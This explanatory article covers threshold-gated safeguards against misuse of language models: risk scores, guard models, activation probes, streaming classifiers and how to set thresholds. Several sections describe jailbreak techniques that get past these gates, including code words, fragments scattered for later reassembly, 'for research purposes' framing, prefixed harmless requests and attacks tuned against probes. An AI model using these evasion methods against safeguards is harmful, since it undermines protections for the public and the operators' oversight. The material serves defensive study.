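# AI safeguards that act only above a risk threshold, and how their triggers fail

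## What a threshold-gated safeguard is

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can help with cyberattacks as well as homework, so the companies that run them add safeguards against misuse. Many of these safeguards are gates. In a gate, a program estimates how likely each request is to be harmful, and the safeguard affects the answer only if that estimate passes a set limit. Almost all requests fall below the limit and are answered as usual.

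A gate has three parts. The risk score s(x) is the number for an input x, which may be a prompt, an answer, a whole conversation or a step that an AI agent is about to take. The threshold τ is the score above which the gate acts. The action is what happens then, for instance a refusal. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write the decision as

D(x) = 1 if s(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise,

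where 1 means that the gate acts. They take τ from the scores of benign prompts alone. If the operator will accept action on 1% of benign prompts (the false positive budget), τ is the score that 1% of those prompts exceed.

An operator can change the threshold without changing the score. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), a gate on the actions of AI agents, uses the same trained model everywhere and changes only the threshold τ: 0.78 for a high-risk identity service, 0.50 for a data service and 0.38 for a low-risk ticketing service. In that system, higher values are more cautious.

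### One request, from prompt to answer

Suppose a student asks one of Anthropic's Claude models how a certain toxin stops nerve cells from firing. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the gate checks everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory. A passage on a web page can therefore trigger a block even when the student's own words would not.

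*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an exchange classifier, which judges a model's output together with the input that produced it. It scores the prompt alone before the model writes anything, then scores the answer as it grows, a batch of tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. If the score stays below τ through the last token, the student gets the same answer the model would have given without the gate.

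If the score crosses τ, the student may see nothing, or half an answer. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, written for developers, describes the result as an ordinary response with a refusal marker and usually a category, such as "bio" or "cyber". If the developer has set up a fallback, the same request goes to another Claude model, and the response identifies the model that answered. For about an hour afterward, later turns of that conversation may go straight to the fallback model, even if the student has moved on to essay structure.

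### Why not keep the safeguard on all the time

Some safeguards have no threshold. Refusal training changes the model's weights so that it declines harmful requests, and the model uses the changed weights for every answer. Constant steering adds the same vector to the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes to produce each token, for every input. Users may not notice which kind of safeguard caused a refusal, but software can detect the difference. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, refusals written by the model arrive as normal text, while those from a classifier carry the marker.

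Training a model to refuse harmful requests would be the simplest safeguard, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, judge that current training methods are not robust enough. Google DeepMind, where they work, therefore also monitors what users ask. Running a second language model of similar ability over every interaction could double the bill, and a checker that had to read each full answer before release would keep users waiting. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, therefore required their safeguard to keep computing costs reasonable, let answers appear as the model writes them, and rarely bother legitimate users.

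The plainest reason to gate a steering vector is that applying it to every prompt can harm ordinary use. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) found that adding a refusal-inducing vector to every prompt made models refuse harmless requests along with harmful ones. When they added it only if the activations met a similarity condition, Qwen 1.5 Chat's refusals of harmful prompts rose from 45.8% to 90.7%, while its refusals of harmless prompts rose from none to 2.2%. Constant steering can also do damage without causing refusals. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) cites earlier findings that injected vectors harm fluency and general capabilities. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers only when the model's internal state already resembles refusal, and its results on benign benchmarks stay close to those of the unmodified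 model.

Although the gate acts only above the threshold, the system has to score everything, and the operator pays for that even if the gate never acts. The classifiers of Sharma and colleagues added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Their successor, which uses a much cheaper first check, adds roughly 1%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Below τ the gate gives no protection, so developers rarely rely on a gate alone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers as one layer among several, alongside refusal training and later analysis of usage for patterns of misuse.

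### Where a gate reads and what it can do

A gate on the prompt can act before the model writes any harmful text, but it has to predict what the model will write. A gate on the output can read the text but may miss its meaning. Cunningham and colleagues report that attackers had the model call chemical reagents "food flavorings", which looks innocent to a classifier that can't see the prompt. This weakness is a reason to have the gate read the whole exchange. An activation probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the model it protects, needs very little extra compute because the model has already produced those activations. For agents, which run commands and use other software, the gate scores the next action or the series of actions so far.

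The actions differ mostly in how much they take from a user whom the gate has stopped by mistake.

- Refuse. The user gets no answer, or a short notice.
- Stop the stream. The answer breaks off, but whatever has reached the screen stays there, so the cut has to be fast. During tests of the system that Sharma and colleagues built, an implementation error let up to 128 further tokens through after the output classifier had flagged harmful content. One attack looked like a complete success for that reason, although the score and the threshold had both worked.
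- Fall back. A less capable model answers. When Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it chose this action for most flagged requests and argued that an answer from a weaker model is a far better experience than a refusal.
- Steer. The same model answers, with a vector added to its activations.
- Send to review. A person decides. *SAFETY SENTRY* has the outcomes execute, ask and refuse. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a guard for models that work in Bangla, refuses when its unsafe score reaches 0.43, sends the prompt to review when a separate measure of uncertainty reaches 0.45, and otherwise lets it pass.

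An operator can also use a series of increasingly strict actions. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) recommends responding to a conversation that crosses the threshold with a warning and a question about intent, then extra confirmations, then a more conservative model, and finally the end of the session. A mild action makes a low threshold more tolerable because each mistake inconveniences the user less.

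### From content filters to Constitutional Classifiers

The earliest gates on chatbots were filters that developers reused from online content moderation, such as the Perspective API and the moderation services of OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) lists four problems with these filters: they did not distinguish the risks in a user's question from those in an AI's reply, each enforced a fixed policy, customers could not retrain them, and the underlying models were small. The system it introduced, which Meta released in December 2023, was a guard model, a separate language model that classifies content as safe or unsafe. It handled prompts and replies as different tasks, and a developer could read a score from the probability of its first output token. Conditional steering appeared in September 2024, and Constitutional Classifiers followed in January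 2025. Anthropic trained these classifiers on synthetic examples that language models had written from a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content, and the output classifier gave a new score at every token. Anthropic reported that they cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. By 2026, both Anthropic and Google DeepMind were describing activation probes for live traffic.

### Counting the errors

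A gate can be wrong in two directions. The table gives invented counts for a gate that has scored 10,100 requests.

| | Gate acts | Gate does not act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Benign requests | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The 20 harmful requests that got through are misses, and the 100 benign ones that the gate stopped are false positives. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of harmful cases the gate acts on, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of benign cases it acts on, here 100 of 10,000, or 1%. Neither rate depends on how common harmful requests are, because one is calculated only from harmful cases and the other only from benign cases.

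Operators often publish the flag rate instead, which is the share of all requests that the gate stopped. In the table that is 180 of 10,100, or about 1.8%. The flag rate is easy to measure on live traffic because it needs no labels. Cunningham and colleagues report 0.05% for their final system and define it as the proportion of queries refused, so it is strictly a flag rate. Anthropic's summary of the same work calls it a refusal rate on harmless queries, which would make it a false positive rate. The difference between the two rates is small if nearly all traffic is harmless.

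Whether stopping a request counts as a mistake also depends on what the operator meant to stop. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic says it deliberately leaves a safety margin by setting its classifiers to act on some requests that are probably benign. Users still experience those blocks as errors.

A jailbreak is an input built to get a model past its safeguards. Sharma and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it works reliably on the vast majority of queries in a domain and draws out detailed harmful information, which is what a novice would need for a long technical project. A gate can also miss a harmful request that nobody has disguised. A miss doesn't always lead to harm, because the model may refuse by itself or answer badly. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore treat their detection rates as shares of attack prompts caught, not as harmful outputs prevented.

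### Per token, request, session or user

An error rate is hard to interpret without its unit. The output classifier of Sharma and colleagues scores every token, and one score above τ ends the answer, so the gate has 1,000 chances to stop a 1,000-token answer. Even a very low false positive rate per token can therefore stop too many harmless answers.

Sessions work the same way. If a gate wrongly stops a benign request with probability p, and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one wrong stop in a session of n requests is

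1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 0.05% and errors are independent, a session of ten requests has a 0.5% chance of an interruption and a session of a hundred has a 4.9% chance. In practice, errors cluster. A virologist may trigger the gate repeatedly while a novelist never does, and text that triggered it once stays in the conversation and can trigger it again. Clustering lowers the share of sessions interrupted but concentrates the interruptions on a few users, which a per-user average would hide.

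The warning applies to published figures. Anthropic said at the launch of Fable 5 that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Part of the apparent hundredfold gap between that figure and the 0.05% of queries in *Constitutional Classifiers++* comes from counting sessions instead of queries. Fable 5's gate also covered far more subjects, and without the number of queries per session, nobody can tell how much of the gap is due to the difference in units.

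A designer can fix in advance the unit for counting false alerts. *DreamGuard* (2026), a guard for AI agents, sets its threshold using the highest score in each safe trajectory (the full series of steps in a task), so its budget for false alerts applies to whole tasks, however many steps they contain. It has one threshold for putting an agent on hold and another, with a stricter budget, for blocking it.

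### Four ways a trigger fails

The score may not reflect the harm, as when code words make a dangerous answer look like a recipe, and then no value of the threshold τ separates the harmful case from benign ones. The threshold may also be misplaced. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) found that two fine-tuned guard models best balanced catching harm and avoiding false alarms at a threshold near 0.1, well below the customary 0.5. The harm may be spread over many messages or steps, each of which scores low. Or someone may search for inputs that score low. Kramár and colleagues say their probes do not solve this problem, since attackers who adapt to the defence still succeed about as often.

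## How the risk score is computed

An operator can compute risk scores with a general language model given instructions, a guard model trained for the task, or an activation probe attached to the protected model. The three differ in what they learn from examples and in how much computation they add to each request.

### Asking a language model

The quickest way to get a score is to ask an existing language model. The operator pastes the conversation into a template that explains what counts as harmful and asks for a verdict. Nobody has to train anything. But a verdict is only a yes or a no, and a gate needs a number to compare with τ. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, offered the model two possible endings to its answer, one for each verdict, and measured how probable the model found each. If the log-probabilities are ℓ₁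 for "yes" and ℓ₀ for "no", the score is

s = exp(ℓ₁) / (exp(ℓ₁) + exp(ℓ₀)).

The model never writes an answer of its own, so it can't refuse to judge unpleasant text. Such refusals were otherwise common with the test data.

The result depends on the prompt's wording. McKenzie and colleagues tried four templates on each model and saw large differences, especially among small models. Letting the model reason before its verdict is slower and can leave it without a usable one. Llama-3.2-1B, a model with one billion parameters, gave no usable verdict in 77.3% of cases when it reasoned first. Worked examples in the prompt help more. Sharma and colleagues found that a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved as they added examples, but each example lengthened the prompt, and the model still did worse than a smaller one trained for the task.

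### Training a guard model

A guard model is an ordinary language model trained further on labelled examples. Its score can be the probability that it completes a sentence such as "The dialog was" with the word "harmful", or it can come from a value head, a small added layer that turns the guard's internal state at any token into a number. Sharma and colleagues found the first method more accurate for both prompts and answers, but they used a value head for answers because it made it simpler to score text as it arrived.

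A model fresh from pretraining made a better guard than one already trained to be a harmless assistant. The paper attributes this to the idea of harm the assistant has already learned. The assistant may treat all talk of explosives as dangerous, while this guard was supposed to react only to chemical weapons.

Larger guards caught more attacks at the same false positive rate, but they need more computation for each token they score. A common approximation is two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a guard with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token.

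### Attaching a probe

An activation probe takes no text as input. Each layer of the protected model produces a long list of activations for every token. The probe multiplies them by learned weights and adds up the results. Its score is

σ(w·x + b),

where x is the list of activations, w holds one weight for each of them, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the sum z = w·x + b comes to 2, the score is 0.88. If it comes to −3, the score is 0.05. Training looks for the w and b that best separate harmful from harmless examples and leaves the protected model as it was.

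A probe can only score risk if the model already represents something close to harmfulness in its activations. According to Kramár and colleagues, researchers first used probes to find out what information a model's activations contain, and later turned them into safety monitors.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates the compute needed to run a probe on Gemma 3 27B, a Google model. A probe on every layer needs one multiplication and one addition per activation. With 46 layers of 4,096 activations, it needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000 operations per token. The small guard model above needs 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many. McKenzie and colleagues list the same Gemma model with 62 layers of 5,376 activations, which would put the probe at about 667,000 operations and the ratio near 12,000. The probe needs far less compute with either figure. Their own probe uses a single layer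 of Llama-3.3-70B and needs 16,384 operations per token, about a millionth of what an 8-billion-parameter classifier needs.

These figures exclude the work of producing the activations, which the protected model does anyway. A company that rents a model over the internet and receives only text cannot probe its activations.

### Training examples from a written constitution

Guard models and probes both need labelled examples, but real requests for help with chemical weapons are rare, so Sharma and colleagues used synthetic ones. They generated these from a list of rules, called a constitution, that sets out forbidden subjects, such as acquiring, producing or dispersing the most tightly controlled chemical agents, as well as permitted subjects.

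The process has four steps.

1. A model without safety training writes requests that cover every category on both lists.
2. The same model answers them. A second model discards the refusals that slip in.
3. Software rewrites the examples in many ways, for instance by translating them, paraphrasing them or wrapping them in known jailbreak templates, while keeping their meaning.
4. Another model, prompted with descriptions of known jailbreaks, invents new attacks.

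Many of the attacks invented in the fourth step never got an answer to the original question. Training on them made the classifiers worse, so the developers began to filter them. They dropped the step from their later system because the harmless examples that came with it were too close to the forbidden categories and made the boundary less clear.

The permitted list includes harmless chemistry (how soap works), harmful requests from other fields (making a fake ID), and innocent requests (making a sandwich). Including examples from this list in the training data improved robustness to jailbreaks by over 40%. An operator sets τ by looking at how harmless requests score, so a classifier that has learned to give questions about soap a low score lets the operator choose a lower τ, and catch more jailbreaks, at the same false positive rate.

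Even so, the classifier can't draw distinctions that are beyond its ability in the subject. It wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 26% of graduate-level chemistry questions from GPQA, a harder test. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, which suggests that part of the problem is limited ability in chemistry.

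### Prompt, answer or both

An input classifier scores only the prompt, but the prompt is most of the text. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges on Claude.ai, Sharma and colleagues counted an average of 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens. An attacker can evade the classifier by scattering fragments of a harmful question through a long, harmless document and having the model reassemble the question.

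An output classifier scores only the answer, which may state in full a question that the prompt split into pieces. Code words such as "food flavorings" can still get past it, because their meanings are given in the prompt.

An exchange classifier reads both the prompt and the answer. When the model starts to reassemble the fragments, its answer often looks like text in a cipher, and the classifier was trained on ciphers. When the answer uses code words, the classifier can also read the passage that defined them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* built an exchange classifier without special training by giving its input classifier, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 3.5, the growing answer as well as the prompt. Testers found serious weaknesses about half as often per query as in the older pair of classifiers, though this comparison is based on only two weaknesses in the exchange classifier and thirteen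 in the older pair.

The new design used 50% more compute than the older pair, because a Haiku-sized model now had to process the answers too, which a smaller model had done before.

### Scoring an answer while the model writes it

The training labels are a poor fit for scoring an unfinished answer because each label classifies a whole exchange as harmful or harmless, without marking where the harm begins. If the first 200 tokens of an answer cover the history of a nerve agent and the rest covers its production, the "harmful" label applies to the history too.

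A streaming guard has to judge an answer before it is complete. According to *FreoStream* (2026), this causes guards to stop sensitive but harmless answers and to miss jailbreaks whose harm becomes clear only later.

One remedy is to create labels for individual tokens, as the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes. Qwen3Guard's developers cut an answer off after each token, had models complete it several times from there, and checked how many completions a guard model judged unsafe. If the share passed 85%, a second model judged the unfinished text without guessing what came next. The developers took the first token to fail both checks as the start of the harm and labeled every later token unsafe. The method is careful but takes a lot of compute, since each answer needs many completions. *NExT-Guard* (2026) presents a streaming guard that works without token labels.

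Anthropic kept the whole-exchange labels and changed the training. To see why, consider two exchanges from *Constitutional Classifiers++* that begin with the same harmless words. Exchange A goes on to something harmful and has the label 1. Exchange B stays harmless and has the label 0. Ordinary training uses cross-entropy, a penalty of −log q on a harmful example and −log(1 − q) on a harmless one, where q is the predicted probability of harm. During the shared opening the classifier has no way to tell A from B, so it must give both the same q, and the total penalty is

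−log q − log(1 − q).

This loss is smallest at q = 0.5, so the classifier learns to call a harmless opening 50% likely to be harmful. That score correctly predicts how often such exchanges turn harmful in the training data, but it is wrong as a judgment of what the user has read so far. It is also too high for real traffic, where almost all such openings lead to harmless exchanges.

The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* departs from ordinary training in two ways. The first is smoothing. Call the probe's raw sum at token t, before it goes through σ, zₜ. Training replaces it with the average over the last 16 tokens:

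z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16.

Suppose one odd word gets a raw value of 8 while the 15 tokens before it each get −2. On its own, that word would produce a score of 0.9997 and stop the answer. The average over all 16 tokens is −1.4, which gives a score of 0.20, so the answer continues. A window of about 16 tokens worked best, and much longer windows did worse. In live use, the developers instead use an exponential moving average, which gradually reduces the weight of older tokens and needs only one stored number.

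The second change decides how much each token counts in the penalty. Token t gets the weight

aₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σ exp(z̄ᵤ),

where the sum runs over all positions u in the exchange. (The full formula also has a temperature setting, which they left at 1.) Take exchange A again and suppose that z̄ is −4 at each of 100 opening tokens and 3 at each of 20 harmful ones. The whole opening then receives less than half a percent of the weight. The probe can call it harmless at almost no cost, even though the label says harmful, as long as it gives a high score once the harm arrives.

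In a harmless exchange, the same weights penalize even one high score. If z̄ jumps to 3 anywhere in exchange B, that position gets nearly all the weight and a large penalty. This matches how the gate works in practice, where one high score ends the answer even if the other scores are low.

The developers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to break earlier systems. They set every scorer to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. Smoothing and weighting each lowered the share of successful attacks, and using both lowered it most. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded when the probe used activations from every layer, and more succeeded when it used fewer layers. The probe performed nearly as well as a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, which would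 bother the users with the most reason to make them.

A streaming gate can block a harmful answer after the user has already read harmful information. Sharma and colleagues tested their earlier classifiers for this by cutting each blocked answer at the token where the score crossed τ and having a language model judge the text a user would already have read. Of 10,000 jailbreak attempts, 117 (1.17%) had revealed harmful information by that point.

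*SentGuard* (2026) scores an answer at the end of each sentence instead of after every token, and withholds the text until it passes. A large guard then runs far less often and scores complete sentences, but the user receives the answer one sentence at a time. Running less often matters little for a probe, which uses almost no compute per token.

### How well probes do on unfamiliar conversations

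McKenzie and colleagues tested how well a probe could detect "high-stakes" interactions in conversations unlike those it was trained on. An interaction is high-stakes if the model's words or actions could have serious consequences. This category is broader than misuse and includes, for example, a patient asking about chest pain. The results are therefore better evidence of how probes perform in general than of how well a gate would catch attackers.

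The researchers had GPT-4o write about 8,000 training examples in four languages and several tones. The first attempts relied on telltale words, so the researchers had the model invent pairs of situations before writing messages for each. They also removed examples that a simple word counter could classify too easily. For testing, they used six outside collections, including medical transcripts, posts about mental health, and prompts written to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4o labelled these too, and the researchers dropped the cases it marked as ambiguous. Live traffic includes ambiguous cases, so the test was probably easier than real use.

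The measure was AUROC, the probability that a random high-stakes case scores higher than a random low-stakes one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The table compares probes with the same models prompted for a verdict.

| Protected model | Probe | Same model, prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.916 | 0.929 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.887 | 0.877 |

A probe ranks conversations about as well as the underlying model does when asked directly, using a tiny fraction of the computing. With false positives held to 1%, however, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither could be used alone where every false alarm reaches a user.

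According to the researchers' summary, training the probe on 32 more labelled examples from the setting where it would run raised its mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and 256 examples raised it above 0.97, which beat the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. They didn't give the language models the same extra training, so the comparison favours the probe.

They also wrote about 100 tricky prompts by hand to see where the probe fails. In one, a user asks whether it was wrong to fetch a food delivery through the emergency exit. The probe calls this high-stakes, but not if the word "emergency" is removed. Joking about serious matters lowered the score, and so did putting a harmful request in respectable language, such as asking for advice on "responsible money laundering". Adding a harmless request before a harmful one also lowered it. A request for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona, followed by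 one for instructions on harassing people in the street, scored lower than the second request would have alone.

The design of the probe explains some of these errors. It learns one set of weights that scores each token for high stakes and another that sets how much each token counts toward the total. In one example, the word "jammer" scored high for stakes, but most of the attention weight went to "research" and "purposes", so the total was low. People who have learned to add "for research purposes" to their requests are relying on the same weakness, even if they don't know it.

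Other studies suggest that the problem is not limited to single words. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) paired harmful requests with legitimate ones about the same material, such as a security researcher examining harmful instructions to build a filter. The harmful request could score above its partner, but scores still overlapped across pairs, so a probe can order pairs correctly even when no single τ works for all of them. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports that, at the same false alarm rate, monitors of a model's internal harm signal did no better than the model's own behaviour. If that holds widely, such a probe mostly duplicates refusals that the model would have made anyway.

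### Reusing more of the model than a probe does

A middle course between a probe and a separate guard model is to retrain a copy of the protected model's last few layers as a classifier and share all the layers below. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared these options at Anthropic in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They trained every scorer on the same 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which tried to get information about biological weapons. They then tested the scorers on requests disguised in new ways and on prompts that had drawn harmful answers from a model in earlier attacks. They scored only prompts.

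The compute figures below are shares of what the protected model itself uses. The figures for the probes and the retrained layer are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the model's exact design secret.

| Scorer | Added cost | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifier, large | 25% | Slightly below the retrained layer |
| Separate classifier, medium | 9% | Better than any probe |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | Best of those listed here |
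| Probe reading a question added after the prompt | 3% | Between small and medium classifiers |
| Separate classifier, small | 2% | Slightly below the two better probes |
| Separate classifier, smallest | 0.6% | Better than the averaging probe |
| Probe with a moving average over tokens | 0.1% | Between small and medium classifiers |
| Probe on the average of all tokens | 0.1% | Worst |

Retraining one layer gave most of the benefit, and results showed no clear upward trend when 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers were retrained. The retrained models looked mediocre on data like their training set but did well on the unfamiliar test prompts. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues suspect that the large underlying model helps the retrained models generalise.

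A serious limitation of the ranking is that the test prompts came from attackers who were targeting other classifiers and knew nothing about these. A probe sits inside the model that an attacker is trying to manipulate, and the researchers say it might hold up worse than a separate classifier against a direct attack.

### Why two different scorers do better together

If two scorers make different mistakes, averaging them cancels some of the errors. Suppose both have errors of the same variance v, with correlation r between them. The error of their average has variance

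v(1 + r) / 2.

Averaging the scores of two equally accurate scorers halves the error variance if their errors are uncorrelated (r = 0), but does not reduce it if their errors are perfectly correlated (r = 1). A second scorer is therefore useful if it makes different errors from the first, even if it is no more accurate.

A probe and a guard model are good candidates for combining because the probe uses the protected model's activations, while the guard model processes the text independently. *Constitutional Classifiers++* ranked jailbreak attempts by each classifier's score and compared the rankings. The probe's ranking agreed less with that of a fine-tuned Haiku 4.5 than a smaller external classifier's did, although all three were trained on the same kind of data. Averaging the probe's score with Haiku 4.5's stopped clearly more attacks than either did alone, while combining the two external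 classifiers brought only a modest gain.

The average uses the raw values z, before σ squeezes them. The researchers chose the best weights for each pair on the test data itself, which flatters the result, but equal weights did almost as well for the probe and Haiku 4.5. In the final system, when the probe's score is high enough to bring in the second classifier, the combined value is

z = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier).

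McKenzie and colleagues saw the same effect with a fine-tuned Gemma model of a billion parameters. The model did worse than their probe, but averaging the two scores beat using the probe alone. When they used a prompted version of the same model instead, the combination did much worse than the probe alone, because a bad enough classifier adds more error than it cancels.

How independent the mistakes really are is harder to establish than the averages suggest. Consider a simpler arrangement, in which either scorer can block a request and harm gets through only if both miss it. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the probability of a joint miss as

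p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between misses on the same inputs. If each scorer misses 10% and ρ is zero, both miss 1%. If ρ is 0.5, both miss 5.5%, and most of the expected benefit has gone.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards on two older open models of 7 billion parameters, and their results give little support to the assumption that ρ is near zero. On the main model, two runs of the same attack with no safeguard succeeded on many of the same harmful requests, with a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards failed together measurably more often than that. Much of the overlap arose because some requests are easier to get answered than others. Wherever the data were precise enough to tell, more attacks got through the combined safeguards than estimates based on measuring each one separately implied.

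The middle-layer probe had an AUROC of 0.93 on ordinary prompts. On the main model, it blocked none of the prompts that the attack had tuned against it, because the tuning moved their scores into the range of harmless text. The guard model blocked 96% of the prompts tuned against it. Adding the probe to the guard would have gained almost nothing under that attack.

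## Setting the threshold: missed harm against false positives

Even a good scorer gives some benign requests higher scores than some harmful ones, so no threshold τ stops every harmful request without also stopping some benign ones. Lowering τ stops more of both. An operator can choose τ by capping the false positive rate or by assigning a weight to each kind of error.

### A budget or a price

The budget rule takes τ from the scores of a calibration set of benign examples:

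τ = Q₁₋α,

the score that a share α of the set exceeds, where α is the false positive budget. The score doesn't have to be a probability. If an engineer doubled every score, τ would double too, and the gate would make the same decisions.

*Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) describes the general aim of keeping the more serious error below a fixed limit, then making the other error as rare as possible. For a safeguard against chemical weapons, missing a harmful request seems like the more serious error, yet operators usually cap false positives. One practical reason is that they have plenty of benign traffic for measuring false positives, while harmful requests are rare and attackers keep changing them.

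The price rule compares expected costs. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, c_FP the cost of a false positive and c_miss the cost of a miss. Acting costs (1 − p) · c_FP on average, and letting the request through costs p · c_miss. Acting is cheaper when

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_miss).

If missing a harmful request is 99 times as bad as a false positive, the safeguard should act on any request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful, even though most requests near that threshold are benign. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) makes the same point with the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate. Anthropic applies the same logic when it deliberately blocks some requests that are probably benign.

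A milder action lowers c_FP, the loss from a false positive, and so justifies a lower threshold. If refusing a benign request causes a loss of 1 unit and a miss causes a loss of 99, the threshold is 1%. If a fallback answer causes the user a loss of only 0.2 units, the threshold drops to 0.2/99.2, or about 0.2%.

This calculation assumes that the fallback prevents as much harm as the refusal. Elkan's full formula also accounts for the harm that remains after the gate acts, which amounts to replacing c_miss with the harm that the action prevents. Suppose a warning inconveniences a benign user by 0.05 units but prevents only a tenth of the harm, or 9.9 units. The threshold is then 0.05/9.95, or 0.5%. The warning is milder than the fallback but needs a higher threshold because it prevents so little of the harm.

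An operator can also set a separate limit on false positives for each action. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) does this for a phishing and spam filter. At most 10% of legitimate emails should go to an analyst or face a stricter action, at most 1% should go to a specialist or be blocked automatically, and at most 0.5% should be blocked automatically. The paper gives the example of a security team that receives 50,000 emails a day. For that team, a 10% limit allows nearly 5,000 legitimate emails a day to reach human staff, so an action that is mild for the user can still create a lot of work for the operator.

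The price rule has a demanding requirement: p must be the true probability of harm on live traffic. Developers often train guard models on sets in which half the examples are harmful, and the resulting scores are far too high for traffic in which almost nothing is. Elkan proves how to correct a probability when the share of harmful cases changes from b to b′. In terms of odds, the correction is

p′/(1 − p′) = p/(1 − p) × [b′/(1 − b′)] / [b/(1 − b)].

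Suppose a guard's scores are accurate probabilities on a training set where half the cases are harmful. A score of 0.99 then means the odds of harm are 99 to 1. If only 1 in 10,000 live requests is harmful, the same score means odds of 99 to 9,999, or a probability just under 1%. With the costs above, that is slightly below the threshold for blocking, so the gate should let the request through.

The correction assumes that only the proportions of harmful and harmless requests have changed, so harmful requests in live use still look like those in training. Attackers have a strong incentive to make theirs look different. The budget rule avoids this assumption by leaving harmful requests out of the calculation, but it therefore doesn't account for how much harm gets through.

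### When harm is rare

Suppose a gate scores a million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, and flags 90% of the harmful ones. Precision is the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful.

| False positive rate | False positives | Harmful exchanges caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | about 5,000 | 90 | 1.8% |
| 0.05% | about 500 | 90 | 15% |

In general, if a share π of exchanges is harmful, D is the detection rate and F the false positive rate,

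precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F).

When π is tiny, precision depends almost entirely on F. Raising detection from 90% to 100% in the first row would increase precision only from 1.8% to 2.0%.

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before chatbots. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, begins with a medical test that is correct for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson then considers a small computer network that writes a million log records a day, about 20 of them produced by intruders. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on about 1 in 100,000 harmless records, two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it raised a false alarm on 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real. Axelsson worries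 that the person who has to respond would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

That worry applies directly to a gate that sends cases to human review. A gate that refuses automatically has no reviewers to tire of false alarms, so low precision alone is not a reason to reject it. In the first row of the table, the gate stops about 56 benign exchanges for each harmful one it catches. It is better than no gate if a miss does more than about 56 times as much harm as a false positive. Exchanges that score just above τ are less likely to be harmful than the average exchange the gate stops, though, so a somewhat higher threshold might still be better.

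Test sets often overstate precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) because about half of their examples are harmful. In the email experiments of Bista and colleagues, one classifier had a precision of 99.2% on a test set that was 51% phishing and spam, but 70.7% at the same threshold when only 2% of the emails were phishing. At 1 harmful email in 10,000, the same error rates would give a precision of about 1.2%. Small changes in the false positive rate therefore matter more when harm is rare. With 2% phishing, a stricter way of setting the threshold reduced that classifier's false positives from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails, while recall (the share of harmful emails detected) fell only from 99.6% to 99.5%.

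### How a high AUROC can hide a weak gate

As an operator lowers τ from the highest score to the lowest, the false positive rate and the detection rate both rise from 0 to 100%. Plotting the detection rate against the false positive rate gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and AUROC is the area under it. A gate operates at a single point on the curve, usually one with a low false positive rate. The part of the curve with false positive rates below 1% can add at most 0.01 to the AUROC. A scorer that ranks 1% of benign requests above every harmful one and gets everything else right has an AUROC of 0.99, but it catches no harmful requests with any false positive budget below 1%.

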